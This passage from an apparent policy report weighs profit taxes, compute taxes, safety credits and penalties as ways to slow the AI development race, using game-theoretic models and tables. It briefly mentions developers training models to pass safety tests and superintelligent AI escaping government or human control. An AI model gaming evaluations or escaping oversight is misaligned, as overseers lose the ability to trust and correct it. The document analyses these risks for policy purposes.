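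### What governments already provide

Most of the federal support that researchers have measured comes through the tax code. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which advises Congress, estimated that the 2025 tax law's permanent write-off for new equipment would reduce federal revenue by $362.7 billion between 2025 and 2034. Companies in every industry can claim the write-off, but technology companies, including chipmakers and telecommunications firms, claimed more of these deductions in 2022 than drug, oil and large defense companies combined. The write-off excludes equipment used mainly abroad, which encourages companies to build data centers in the United States.

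The write-off lets a company deduct the full cost of computers at once instead of over six tax years, but it doesn't change the total deducted. At an 8% annual discount rate and today's 21% tax rate, deducting $1 billion of AI chips at once is worth about $26 million more than spreading the deductions, by this report's calculation. At a 50% tax rate, the gain would be $62 million. The deduction itself would save $500 million at that rate, compared with $210 million today, so this kind of support grows automatically when the tax rises.

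The same law lets companies immediately deduct the cost of American research, including some from earlier years. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a committee estimate that the retroactive part would be worth $67 billion to corporations in 2026. Like the fixed grant above, a tax break for research a company has already done gives a zealot more to spend but doesn't make new research cheaper.

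The largest technology companies have benefited most. According to ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), Microsoft received $18.7 billion in federal income tax breaks in 2025, Alphabet $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion and Meta $13.7 billion. For Alphabet and Meta, the breaks equaled about a fifth of their capital spending that year. Ramzanali argues that AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has contributed, once decades of government research are included.

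The tax breaks' effect on investment is less clear. Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Reap Tax Boon as Law's Boost for Investment Kicks In* (2025) reported that business advocates credited the law with raising capital spending, and named Meta among the companies whose spending had grown faster since July. But Meta also had commercial reasons to build. Amazon's federal income tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to a letter from Warren quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Find Profitable Corporations Paid Little or No Federal Income Tax*. The difference is less than 4% of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

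States compete for data centers with tax exemptions of their own. Wisconsin could forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028, according to *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026). The state has attracted projects including a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The campus should eventually pay a lot of local property tax, but much of the early increase in revenue will go toward its infrastructure.

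Governments also support AI more directly. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers that July, and in November it lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. The defense contracts are small compared with the tax breaks, but loans and public stakes could become much larger if private investors lost interest.

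China supports its industry through state investment funds, including a 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) fund for chipmaking, set up in 2024, and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies, set up in 2025. Even the larger fund is about a third of what Meta plans to invest in 2026, and it will be spent over several years. Chinese companies also spend heavily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba announced plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

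None of this support was a response to a tax on AI profits, and most of it would presumably continue whether or not Congress passed one. Governments would have to add more support to offset such a tax. Deductions would increase support automatically unless Congress limited them, but new grants or contracts would need a political decision.

### Why a government might want its developers to hurry

National security is the strongest motive for governments to make up the difference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defense that nothing could get through. A country whose rival had such an AI could no longer deter a nuclear attack. If the rival's AI also improved itself quickly, the country might never catch up.

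A government that believed this would see its developers' computing power as a kind of weapon. The United States spends more than $850 billion a year on defense, so it could easily replace $50 billion that developers would have spent on the race but lost to a profit tax. Such a government might also fear that slowing down alone would make the world more dangerous, because a less careful country would finish first.

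Some officials already talk this way. In September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Senator Rounds's objection that a tax would send AI development elsewhere rests on the same concern about China. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that rejects the case for racing, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

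Companies have an interest in encouraging this view because it helps them argue for tax breaks, though executives may also sincerely believe it. In August 2026, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Rendall and colleagues think a race would make the United States less safe, because the country might lose, frighten a rival into starting a war, or build an AI that no government could control. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence yet. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent AI. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead.

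*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have good reason to attack before it was finished. AI powerful enough to defeat another country's armed forces might also escape its own government's control. If this argument is right, governments have a strong reason to avoid a race, but they would have to recognize the danger to act on it, and a government that thinks only its rival is in danger will keep racing.

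### Whether tax revenue gives a government a reason to hurry

A government that takes a larger share of AI profits loses more when a safety rule delays a launch. If the delay costs a developer $10 billion in profit, the Treasury loses $2.1 billion at today's 21% rate and $5 billion at a 50% rate. Officials who have to balance the budget might then pressure safety regulators.

Some state budgets already depend on the AI boom. Marsden reports that Minnesota credited AI investment for a better budget forecast, and that California raised its revenue projections by $53 billion over three years, largely because of gains on technology shares. Analysts warned that a fall in AI stocks could quickly undermine California's revenue. These states came to rely on AI through ordinary taxes, so rejecting a new profit tax wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

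But a government that profits from AI doesn't always benefit from a race. If all three developers in Gan's model paid tax to the same government, that government would collect tax on the prize whoever won. If it could also set one pace for all three, its hurdle for a month's delay would be 0.25%, the same as when the developers all wait together, rather than the 8.25% for a developer racing on its own.

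A government has more reason to hurry if some of the developers are foreign, because it collects no tax from them. The table shows the hurdle for a government that cares only about revenue and can set the pace of its own developers. The figures come from this report's extension of Gan's model.

| Where the developers pay tax | Hurdle with a flat tax on all profits | Hurdle with a tax on the winner's prize alone |
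|---|---|---|
| All three at home | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Two at home, one abroad | 2.25% | 4.1% |
| One at home, two abroad | 8.25% | 15.75% |

A tax on the prize alone, which earlier looked better than a flat tax, would slow the companies. But a government that relied on it would have more reason to race foreign rivals, since it would earn nothing if a foreign company won. Real governments would also collect ordinary taxes, so their hurdle would fall somewhere between the two columns.

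The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so its interest in revenue should give it much less reason to hurry than competition gives the companies. That interest is a stronger reason to hurry for a country with a single national champion. The same is true for a government that owns shares in only one developer, unless it collects enough tax from the others to make up for that. Senator Sanders's fund would avoid this problem within the United States by owning half of each of the largest AI companies.

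Politicians may care more about the next election than about total revenue. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single rational actor and leaves out the four-year presidential cycle. With two domestic developers and a flat tax, a government's hurdle would rise from 2.25% to about 3.4% if it discounted the future by 1% a month instead of 0.25%. The government would still be less eager to race than the companies, but safety rules would have to last through years of budget disputes.

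### When states would rather hold back

The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model competition between states this way in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

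Roussel and colleagues find that either description can be right, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. In their model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and losing the race is worth nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%, but it risks losing control. By this report's calculation from the model's formulas, breaking the pause isn't worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be at least 8.9 times as bad, a state would pause even while its rival raced. Between those values, each state pauses if it trusts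 the other to pause and otherwise races.

The table shows how these thresholds change. Costs are multiples of the value of winning safely.

| Situation | Cost at which a joint pause can last | Cost at which a state would pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, but the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

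Governments that fear human extinction could easily exceed the lower thresholds. But if racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a joint pause would last in the first situation only if a catastrophe were at least 2.9 times as bad as winning would be good. A state with a clear technological lead may choose to pause while a rival far behind keeps racing, because racing is the rival's only realistic chance of winning.

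A country's own profit tax wouldn't change these thresholds unless it changed what that country gained by beating its rival. An agreement between countries to share the benefits of AI would lower the thresholds (see the second row).

Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for states to cooperate. But Trump's statements in 2026 suggest that concern about AI can rise without replacing the desire to win.

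An agreement would have to survive attempts to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that leads by six months. If only the leader stopped, its rival would need 12 months to catch up, because much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A short pause would therefore be less dangerous than the size of the lead suggests. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, however, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

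A joint pause could benefit both countries, but in Gan's example it lasts only 18.9 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could finish, and the less time the other would have to respond. Preventing this would take more and more monitoring, until the monitoring cost more than the pause was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan describes these inputs as illustrative, but the example shows why governments that want restraint might still support their developers in case an agreement fails.

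Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can raise the global risk while the other country keeps racing. Rules that delay the leader mainly late in the race, when its AI is very capable, can let the rival catch up at the most dangerous stage. A tax that slowed only American developers might have a similar effect, depending on when the delay came.

Governments could also spend the money on protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defenses against hostile AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make a preventive war less likely by showing rivals that it would hold back. Both are ways to pursue national security without replacing the money a profit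 tax takes from developers.

### Taking support away or attaching conditions

American states have begun to reduce their support. According to Marsden, Maine and Nebraska have repealed tax incentives for data centers, and New Jersey has halved a planned $500 million tax credit program. Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have moved to pause or restrict new tax breaks. North Carolina ended its sales tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use, which should raise about $21.4 million in the 2027 fiscal year.

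Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity in July 2026, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. By this report's calculation, a campus that used one gigawatt around the clock would pay about $96 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $15 billion cost of the Wisconsin campus, which will have a capacity of nearly one gigawatt. Virginia also keeps no more than $600 million a year from the tax and refunds the rest to operators. The tax shows that governments don't always protect the industry, but it is too small to show what Washington would do if a tax threatened America's lead.

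In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would deny AI data centers the immediate write-off for equipment. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Most of the money would come early, and the change would slightly reduce revenue from 2034, because companies would still deduct the same costs later. They also warn that the bill could drive AI investment abroad.

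Warner's bill would make an exception for data centers with high environmental ratings. Congress could attach safety conditions to tax breaks in the same way, so that a developer received support only if it tested its models properly. But a company that made enough money without the support could ignore the conditions.

The effect of returning the money also depends on whether developers have to win to get it. In Gan's model, a tax that took two thirds of the prize lowered the hurdle to 4.5%. If the government paid the revenue back to the winner, the hurdle would return to 8.25%. If it promised all three developers equal payments after the takeoff period, regardless of who won, the hurdle would fall to 3.25% by this report's calculation, because each would have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by winning. Spending the same money on chips during the race could speed up all three.

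## The case for taxing computing power or unsafe conduct instead

Instead of taxing AI profits, a government could try to slow the race with a compute tax, a tax on the computing power used to train or run AI models. This would make faster development more expensive. The government could also use a safety-conditional levy, a tax or credit whose size depends on how safely a developer behaves.

### What a higher price for computing power does

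In the contest described earlier, three developers each spend $200 million competing for a $900 million prize. Suppose they spend it all on chips, and a tax doubles the price of a chip. By this report's calculation, each developer still spends $200 million, but half of that goes to the state, so each buys half as many chips. Each still has a one-in-three chance of winning and makes $100 million on average, because the chips they gave up had only offset one another. The state collects $300 million. A 50% tax on winnings slows the race equally but halves the developers' average profit.

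Developers could deduct a compute tax from their taxable profit, as they can other costs. Chips would still cost twice as much relative to the prize, so the deduction wouldn't cancel the tax's effect.

Buying fewer chips doesn't necessarily make developers safer, because safety research needs chips too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p depends on the computing power it gives to performance, Xₚ:

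p = B·Xₚ^β

Its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, depend on the computing power it gives to safety, Xₛ, and on how capable its model is:

s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

The constants A and B measure how productive the developer is. Adding 1% to safety computing raises the odds of safety by about α%, and adding 1% to performance computing raises performance by about β%. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder a model is to keep safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 2, a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by about 2%.

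A developer that buys 1% more computing power for both purposes changes its odds of safety by α − θβ percent. If this number is negative, buying more makes the developer more dangerous, so a higher price for computing power makes it safer. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price reduces the risk if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, the tax raises the risk because the safety lost from buying less computing power outweighs the danger avoided.

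The table gives this report's own solutions of the model for two identical developers, with α and β both set at 0.5. Without a tax, each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the combined risk 19%. The loss to each developer from a disaster is half the value of winning. The tax doubles the price of computing power.

| How much capability undermines safety (θ) | Change in computing power bought | Risk if the tax covers all computing power | Risk if the tax exempts safety work |
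|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| 1 | −50% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | −47% | 17.8% | 16.5% |

*The second column refers to the tax on all computing power.*

A tax that roughly halves the computing power each developer buys changes the risk by at most about two percentage points, and sometimes raises it. If safety work is exempt, the tax lowers the risk in all three cases. But the same chips can be used for safety work and for ordinary research, so the exemption would tempt developers to label ordinary research as safety research.

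Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out time, and extra time may be the main benefit of a slower race. If safety researchers keep learning while developers hold back, as they do in Gan's model, a compute tax could achieve more than Jensen and colleagues' model implies.

Jensen and colleagues also studied what happens when some developers pay less than others. If one developer has no other reason to hurry, a large enough discount for it can bring the risk close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. Smaller discounts can increase the risk, even when they go to the more careful company, because a rival that falls behind may skimp on safety to catch up. Helping the more careful company is reliably better only if its rival badly underestimates how hard safety is and the danger comes from the winner alone. A government that exempted its favorite developer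 from a compute tax might therefore increase the risk.

### Taxing training or taxing use

Developers use computing power to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. A tax on training falls on the work that advances the frontier, while a token tax, such as the one in Representative Casar's bill, falls on the use of finished models.

Taxing use alone could speed up the race. If a token tax made it less profitable to serve customers, a developer might move some of its chips into research. But the tax would also reduce the revenue that pays for research and the profit a developer expects from winning, so the overall effect is uncertain. It would depend partly on whether the tax covered tokens that developers use internally, such as when AI agents write code for the next model.

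A separate safety argument supports taxing the use of AI models. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* quotes Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax each time a program calls a language model. Slesinsky wanted to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops, since a model that waits for a person's next message gives that person time to think. Such a tax might reduce accidents with existing models, but it isn't designed to slow the development of new ones.

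A tax on training would address the race more directly. In Gan's model, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% of a racing developer's expected payoff. By this report's calculation, a tax of 1.25% of that payoff for each month gained would lower the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.25% to 4.5%. Taking two thirds of the prize has the same effect. A tax of about 2.67% would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, the same hurdle the three developers would face if they chose one pace together.

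A flat charge per chip would only approximate this. Putting another percentage point of computing power into research brings developers' arrival forward by about three days if they already put in half, but by about 25 days if they put in 8.4%. A flat charge therefore costs developers much more per day gained when they are racing at full speed than when they have already slowed down.

### The objections to a compute tax

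The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on technology, gives four objections in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. Two are that taxing computing power would do little to protect government revenue and that AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment. Even if both are correct, they don't affect the case for using the tax to reduce danger.

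ITIF has more relevant objections, including that a compute tax would slow the spread of a technology that could raise living standards. The Congressional Budget Office expects American productivity to grow by 1.4% a year between 2025 and 2035, compared with growth that often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. ITIF warns that higher costs would discourage small firms and hurt industries that already rely on AI, such as drug development and weather forecasting.

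This argument is stronger against taxing use than against taxing training. A tax on training would make the next model more expensive to build, but a hospital could keep using an existing model at about the same price. The hospital would have to wait longer for a better model, which is a real drawback. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race is, which ITIF doesn't consider.

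ITIF also argues that investment would move abroad, leaving global development no slower and the United States weaker. Developers are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates wants to become a center for the industry. Developers could easily escape a tax on data centers in the United States by building elsewhere. Congress could instead tax any company that sells a model to Americans, based on the computing power it used for training anywhere in the world. Moving a data center to Brazil would then not lower a company's tax, but the tax still wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer with no American customers.

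If racing developers endanger other people, there is a case for taxing the danger, much as a carbon tax charges for pollution. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that computing isn't a vice like smoking, and quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Economists usually prefer to tax final products rather than inputs, because a tax on an input such as steel distorts how companies make everything that contains it. But that preference assumes the input doesn't harm outsiders.

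The stronger objection to taxing computing power is that it is a poor measure of danger. A chip used to detect fraud would be taxed the same as one used to train an uncontrollable model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold, presuming that a model needs extra safety duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A tax with a similarly high threshold would spare most businesses, but a careful developer above it would still pay as much as a reckless one.

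### Paying developers to be safer

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax system to distinguish between careful and reckless developers. They say AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the laboratories keep the rewards while society bears the worst risks. Because the White House wants to remove barriers to AI, the two authors look for a policy that wouldn't seem to hold American companies back. They suggest a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a rule that would take back tax breaks from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

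A tax credit directly reduces a company's tax bill. If the credit were 20%, a developer that spent an extra $10 million on safety research would owe $2 million less, so it would have more reason to do the research without having less reason to develop AI. Alphabet could use the credit immediately. However, OpenAI and xAI owe no federal income tax, and Anthropic probably owes little, so the credit would give them nothing immediately unless they could receive it as cash, sell it or use it against another tax.

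The choice of baseline can also weaken a tax credit. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would reward only spending above the previous year's level. This avoids paying companies for what they already do, but higher spending this year reduces next year's credit. With a 20% credit, a developer whose spending rises each year would earn $200,000 now for an extra $1 million and lose $200,000 a year later. At an 8% interest rate, it would gain only about $15,000, equivalent to a 1.5% credit. Measuring spending against a fixed year would avoid the problem.

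The consumer incentives would resemble tax credits for energy-efficient appliances. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025), an earlier draft of the proposal, describes an "AI Reliability Credit" for products that independent certifiers consider safe. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* makes a similar case for rewards, citing Volvo, which built its brand on safety while other carmakers competed on horsepower. However, a seat belt protects the driver, whereas the buyer of an AI product bears very little of the risk of a catastrophe. A credit for buyers would also make the market more valuable. If certification were easy, every developer would qualify, and the credit would mostly increase the reward for winning the race.

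Taking back tax breaks could be a serious threat to a company that receives as many as Alphabet does. A company without taxable profit has less to lose at first, although the state could bar it from deducting its losses later. The earlier draft also includes tax surcharges that wouldn't depend on past tax breaks and would grow with the danger a developer creates.

Subsidies can also displace safety spending instead of adding to it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training. If the agencies already pay for some, they cut back when the provider does more, and the total doesn't rise until the provider alone does more than the agencies had wanted. A subsidy therefore has to go to the agencies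 if they already spend on safety, and to the provider only if they spend nothing.

Tsoy also finds that audits backed by fines never reduce total safety investment in the model, while higher fines for accidents increase it. Both policies reduce profits and could drive companies out of the market. Subsidies raise safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. The model covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, and assumes perfect enforcement. It leaves out catastrophes and races between frontier developers, so it is better evidence about how to design a subsidy than about how much danger a subsidy would prevent.

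### Rewards or penalties

Whether a government should reward careful developers or penalize careless ones may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers who each either take precautions or skip them. Skipping them could, for example, make a developer 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

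If the chance of disaster is below 33%, the developers are better off as a group without precautions, because the extra speed makes up for the disasters. Above 78%, they take precautions without encouragement. Between those figures, both would do better if both took precautions, but each is tempted to skip them because the faster developer takes the whole prize.

In a model by Han and colleagues, careful developers can punish a reckless rival by slowing it down or reward a careful one by speeding it up. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Punishment usually works better when the risk is moderate, and can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. But when the risk is low, strong punishment can discourage risks worth taking, which rewards don't do. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties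 may be better once people know it is high.

The developers in this model impose the penalties themselves, so the results apply to taxes only by analogy. The lower threshold also counts only the developers' own losses. If a disaster would harm millions of other people, precautions would be worthwhile at risks far below 33%, and a government would have less reason to worry about discouraging useful risk-taking.

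In the model, the effect of a tax on unsafe conduct also depends heavily on detection. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50%, and a developer thinks its rival is as likely to be careful as careless. By this report's calculation, skipping precautions would earn the developer 2.25 times as much on average as taking them. A tax on careless winners would have to take at least 56% of the prize to make precautions the better choice. If auditors caught only half of the careless winners, even taking the entire prize from those caught wouldn't be enough. A larger fine could make up for weak detection, but only if the developer had other assets to pay it with.

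### Why safer developers might speed up

Han and colleagues' rewards make careful developers faster, which may be a drawback if speed itself is dangerous. Gan finds that safety work can also speed developers up, even when nobody intends it to. Better safety research reduces the remaining danger, so a developer gains less by waiting and has more reason to get ahead.

The table shows what happens in Gan's model when every developer has to give a larger share of its computing power to safety. The last column adds the common rule described earlier, which sets one research share for all three developers.

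| Computing power used for safety | Used for research in a race | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk with a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a 25% safety share, the developers use all their remaining computing power for research, leaving none for customers. The risk falls by about 21 percentage points. This report estimates, by interpolating from Gan's other results, that it would have fallen to about 46% if research had stayed at half of computing power. The faster research therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit. A credit that paid for this much safety work would be valuable in the model, but developers would still be racing, and most of the original risk would remain.

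The speed rule that brings the risk down to about 4% would hold developers back for years, which may be politically impossible. Gan also considers a rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months. With no increase in safety work, this rule cuts the risk to 47%, a slightly larger reduction than a fivefold increase in safety work achieves during a race. These figures all assume that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk.

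Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

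Because the accord doesn't limit speed, it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Even if the audits led every company to give 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would be 53.6%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would again speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the benefit. The accord's text allows Congress to turn the promises into law later. Gan points out that this would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed. Gan's model can't show how well the audits would work, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit from catching a specific dangerous AI system before release.

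A tax on training could serve as a common speed rule, since it would make speed more expensive for every developer it covered. Competing companies that met privately and agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A tax would avoid this problem because companies can pay it without agreeing on anything with each other.

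Congress might find a tax easier to pass than a direct limit on the speed of AI development. As Faivre and Cen explain, the Senate can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Measuring safety well enough to tax it

Tax officials could measure computing power fairly well, because large data centers leave records of chip purchases and electricity use. They would have more trouble separating the computing power used to train models from that used to run them. A developer may have a model answer millions of questions and train it on the best answers, which makes running the model part of training it. Companies could also split one large training project into several smaller ones to stay below a threshold.

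Safety is harder to measure. The simplest measure is spending, which a research credit would use, but companies could relabel work they were already doing as safety research. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Arbel suggests the Internal Revenue Service could use its experience with research credits, require detailed records and rely on the industry's emerging safety benchmarks. The agency already judges whether a project counts as research, but it would need outside experts to judge whether a project made a model less likely to escape human control.

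Officials could instead reward good test results. Test results are closer to what the public cares about, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake would train its models to pass the tests. Good scores are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that a badly chosen measure can leave harmful activity cheap or discourage useful activity. A credit for each completed safety test, for example, would encourage many easy tests rather than a few difficult ones.

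Specific conduct may be the most practical basis for a levy. Auditors can check whether a company gave outside testers a month with the finished model, fixed the problems they found, and delayed the launch when a test failed. Such rules would have addressed the complaint in the Financial Times that OpenAI's testers had only days. Following them wouldn't prove that a model was safe, because a developer could complete every step and still miss a danger nobody had thought to test for.

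Auditors also need a reason to look hard. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors. It can pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which attracts good auditors while many companies are unsafe. If companies improve, auditors earn fewer bounties and have less reason to maintain their skills. Alternatively, the government can pay all auditors regularly and stop paying any that miss an unsafe company. This costs more when companies behave well, but it keeps the auditors in business as a deterrent. It also relies on someone else discovering what the auditors missed, preferably before it causes a disaster.

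Even a well-measured tax might not stop dangerous conduct. Faivre and Cen note that companies may treat a tax as a fee and continue as long as it is profitable. That may be acceptable for small risks, but a government that expected a model to cause a catastrophe would have to forbid its release, however much the developer was willing to pay.

### Comparing the instruments

A compute tax has an advantage over a profit tax when developers want more than money. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, doubling the cost of investment has the same effect as taking half of the prize. Either change cuts the profit-seeker's investment from 2 units to 1.1, and the zealot's by more. If half of the prize is prestige, which the state can't tax, and the profit-seeker values prestige as much as money, then by this report's calculation a 50% tax on the money would reduce its investment only to 1.6 units. A compute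 tax that doubled the cost of investment would still reduce it to 1.1, because a developer needs chips whatever it hopes to win.

A compute tax would also apply to Google's chips without anyone having to decide how much of its advertising profit comes from AI. It would still have to be very large to have much effect. The four biggest technology companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, so a tax that doubled the price of even a tenth of what they buy would initially cost them over $70 billion a year.

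| Instrument | What it changes at the margin | When developers pay or benefit | How they might avoid or exploit it | Effect if motives are not financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax on profits | Reduces the money gained by winning | After someone wins | Move profits abroad or into other divisions | Weak, unless developers need investors who want a return |
| Tax on training | Makes speed cost more | During the race | Train abroad, split projects or label training as use | Strong if budgets are limited; weak if a backer will pay |
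| Token tax | Makes AI services less profitable | As customers use models | Move services abroad or shift chips to untaxed research | Uncertain; it may reduce revenue or free chips for research |
| Credit for safety research | Makes safety work cheaper | When they file taxes, or later if they have no tax to pay | Relabel ordinary research as safety work | May pay for work they would do anyway and free money for speed |
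| Credit for buyers of certified products | Makes certified products more profitable | When customers buy | Choose a lenient certifier | Weak, except for developers that need the revenue |
| Fine or surcharge for unsafe conduct | Makes skipping precautions cost more | After auditors detect it | Hide problems or train models to pass tests | Strong only if the penalty threatens their budget or control |
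| Loss of past tax breaks | Makes unsafe conduct cost more for companies that have used tax breaks | After officials find a developer unsafe | Dispute the finding, or have few tax breaks to lose | Weak for rich companies and those with few tax breaks |

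## Would investors still pay for the race, and who would drop out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would owe little windfall tax at first, so in the near term the tax could slow them only by making investors less willing to fund the race.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) reported raising $91.6 billion from the sale, including money from extra shares bought by the banks handling it, and about $26 billion more from a private sale to seven technology companies. The two sales together gave investors a little under 8% of the company. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

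OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it wanted $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had received about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. OpenAI now plans to go public in the first half of 2027. Weak demand may not have caused the delay, since *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in September that Altman had called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public".

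Investors in SpaceX bought a rocket business along with xAI, so the share price doesn't reveal what they thought xAI was worth.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.77 trillion (June) |
| Raised at about that valuation | $11 billion so far | $117.6 billion | $75 billion |
| Revenue | About $10 billion, July to September | $33.2 billion, January to September | $18.67 billion, in accounts published in May |
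| Loss | $13.5 billion operating loss, July to September | $567 million operating loss, July to September | $4.9 billion net loss, in the same accounts |
| Public share sale | Planned for early 2027 | November 2026 | June 2026 |

OpenAI's figures come from press reports and the others from company filings. OpenAI's loss includes the cost of paying staff in shares. The adjusted loss was about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*.

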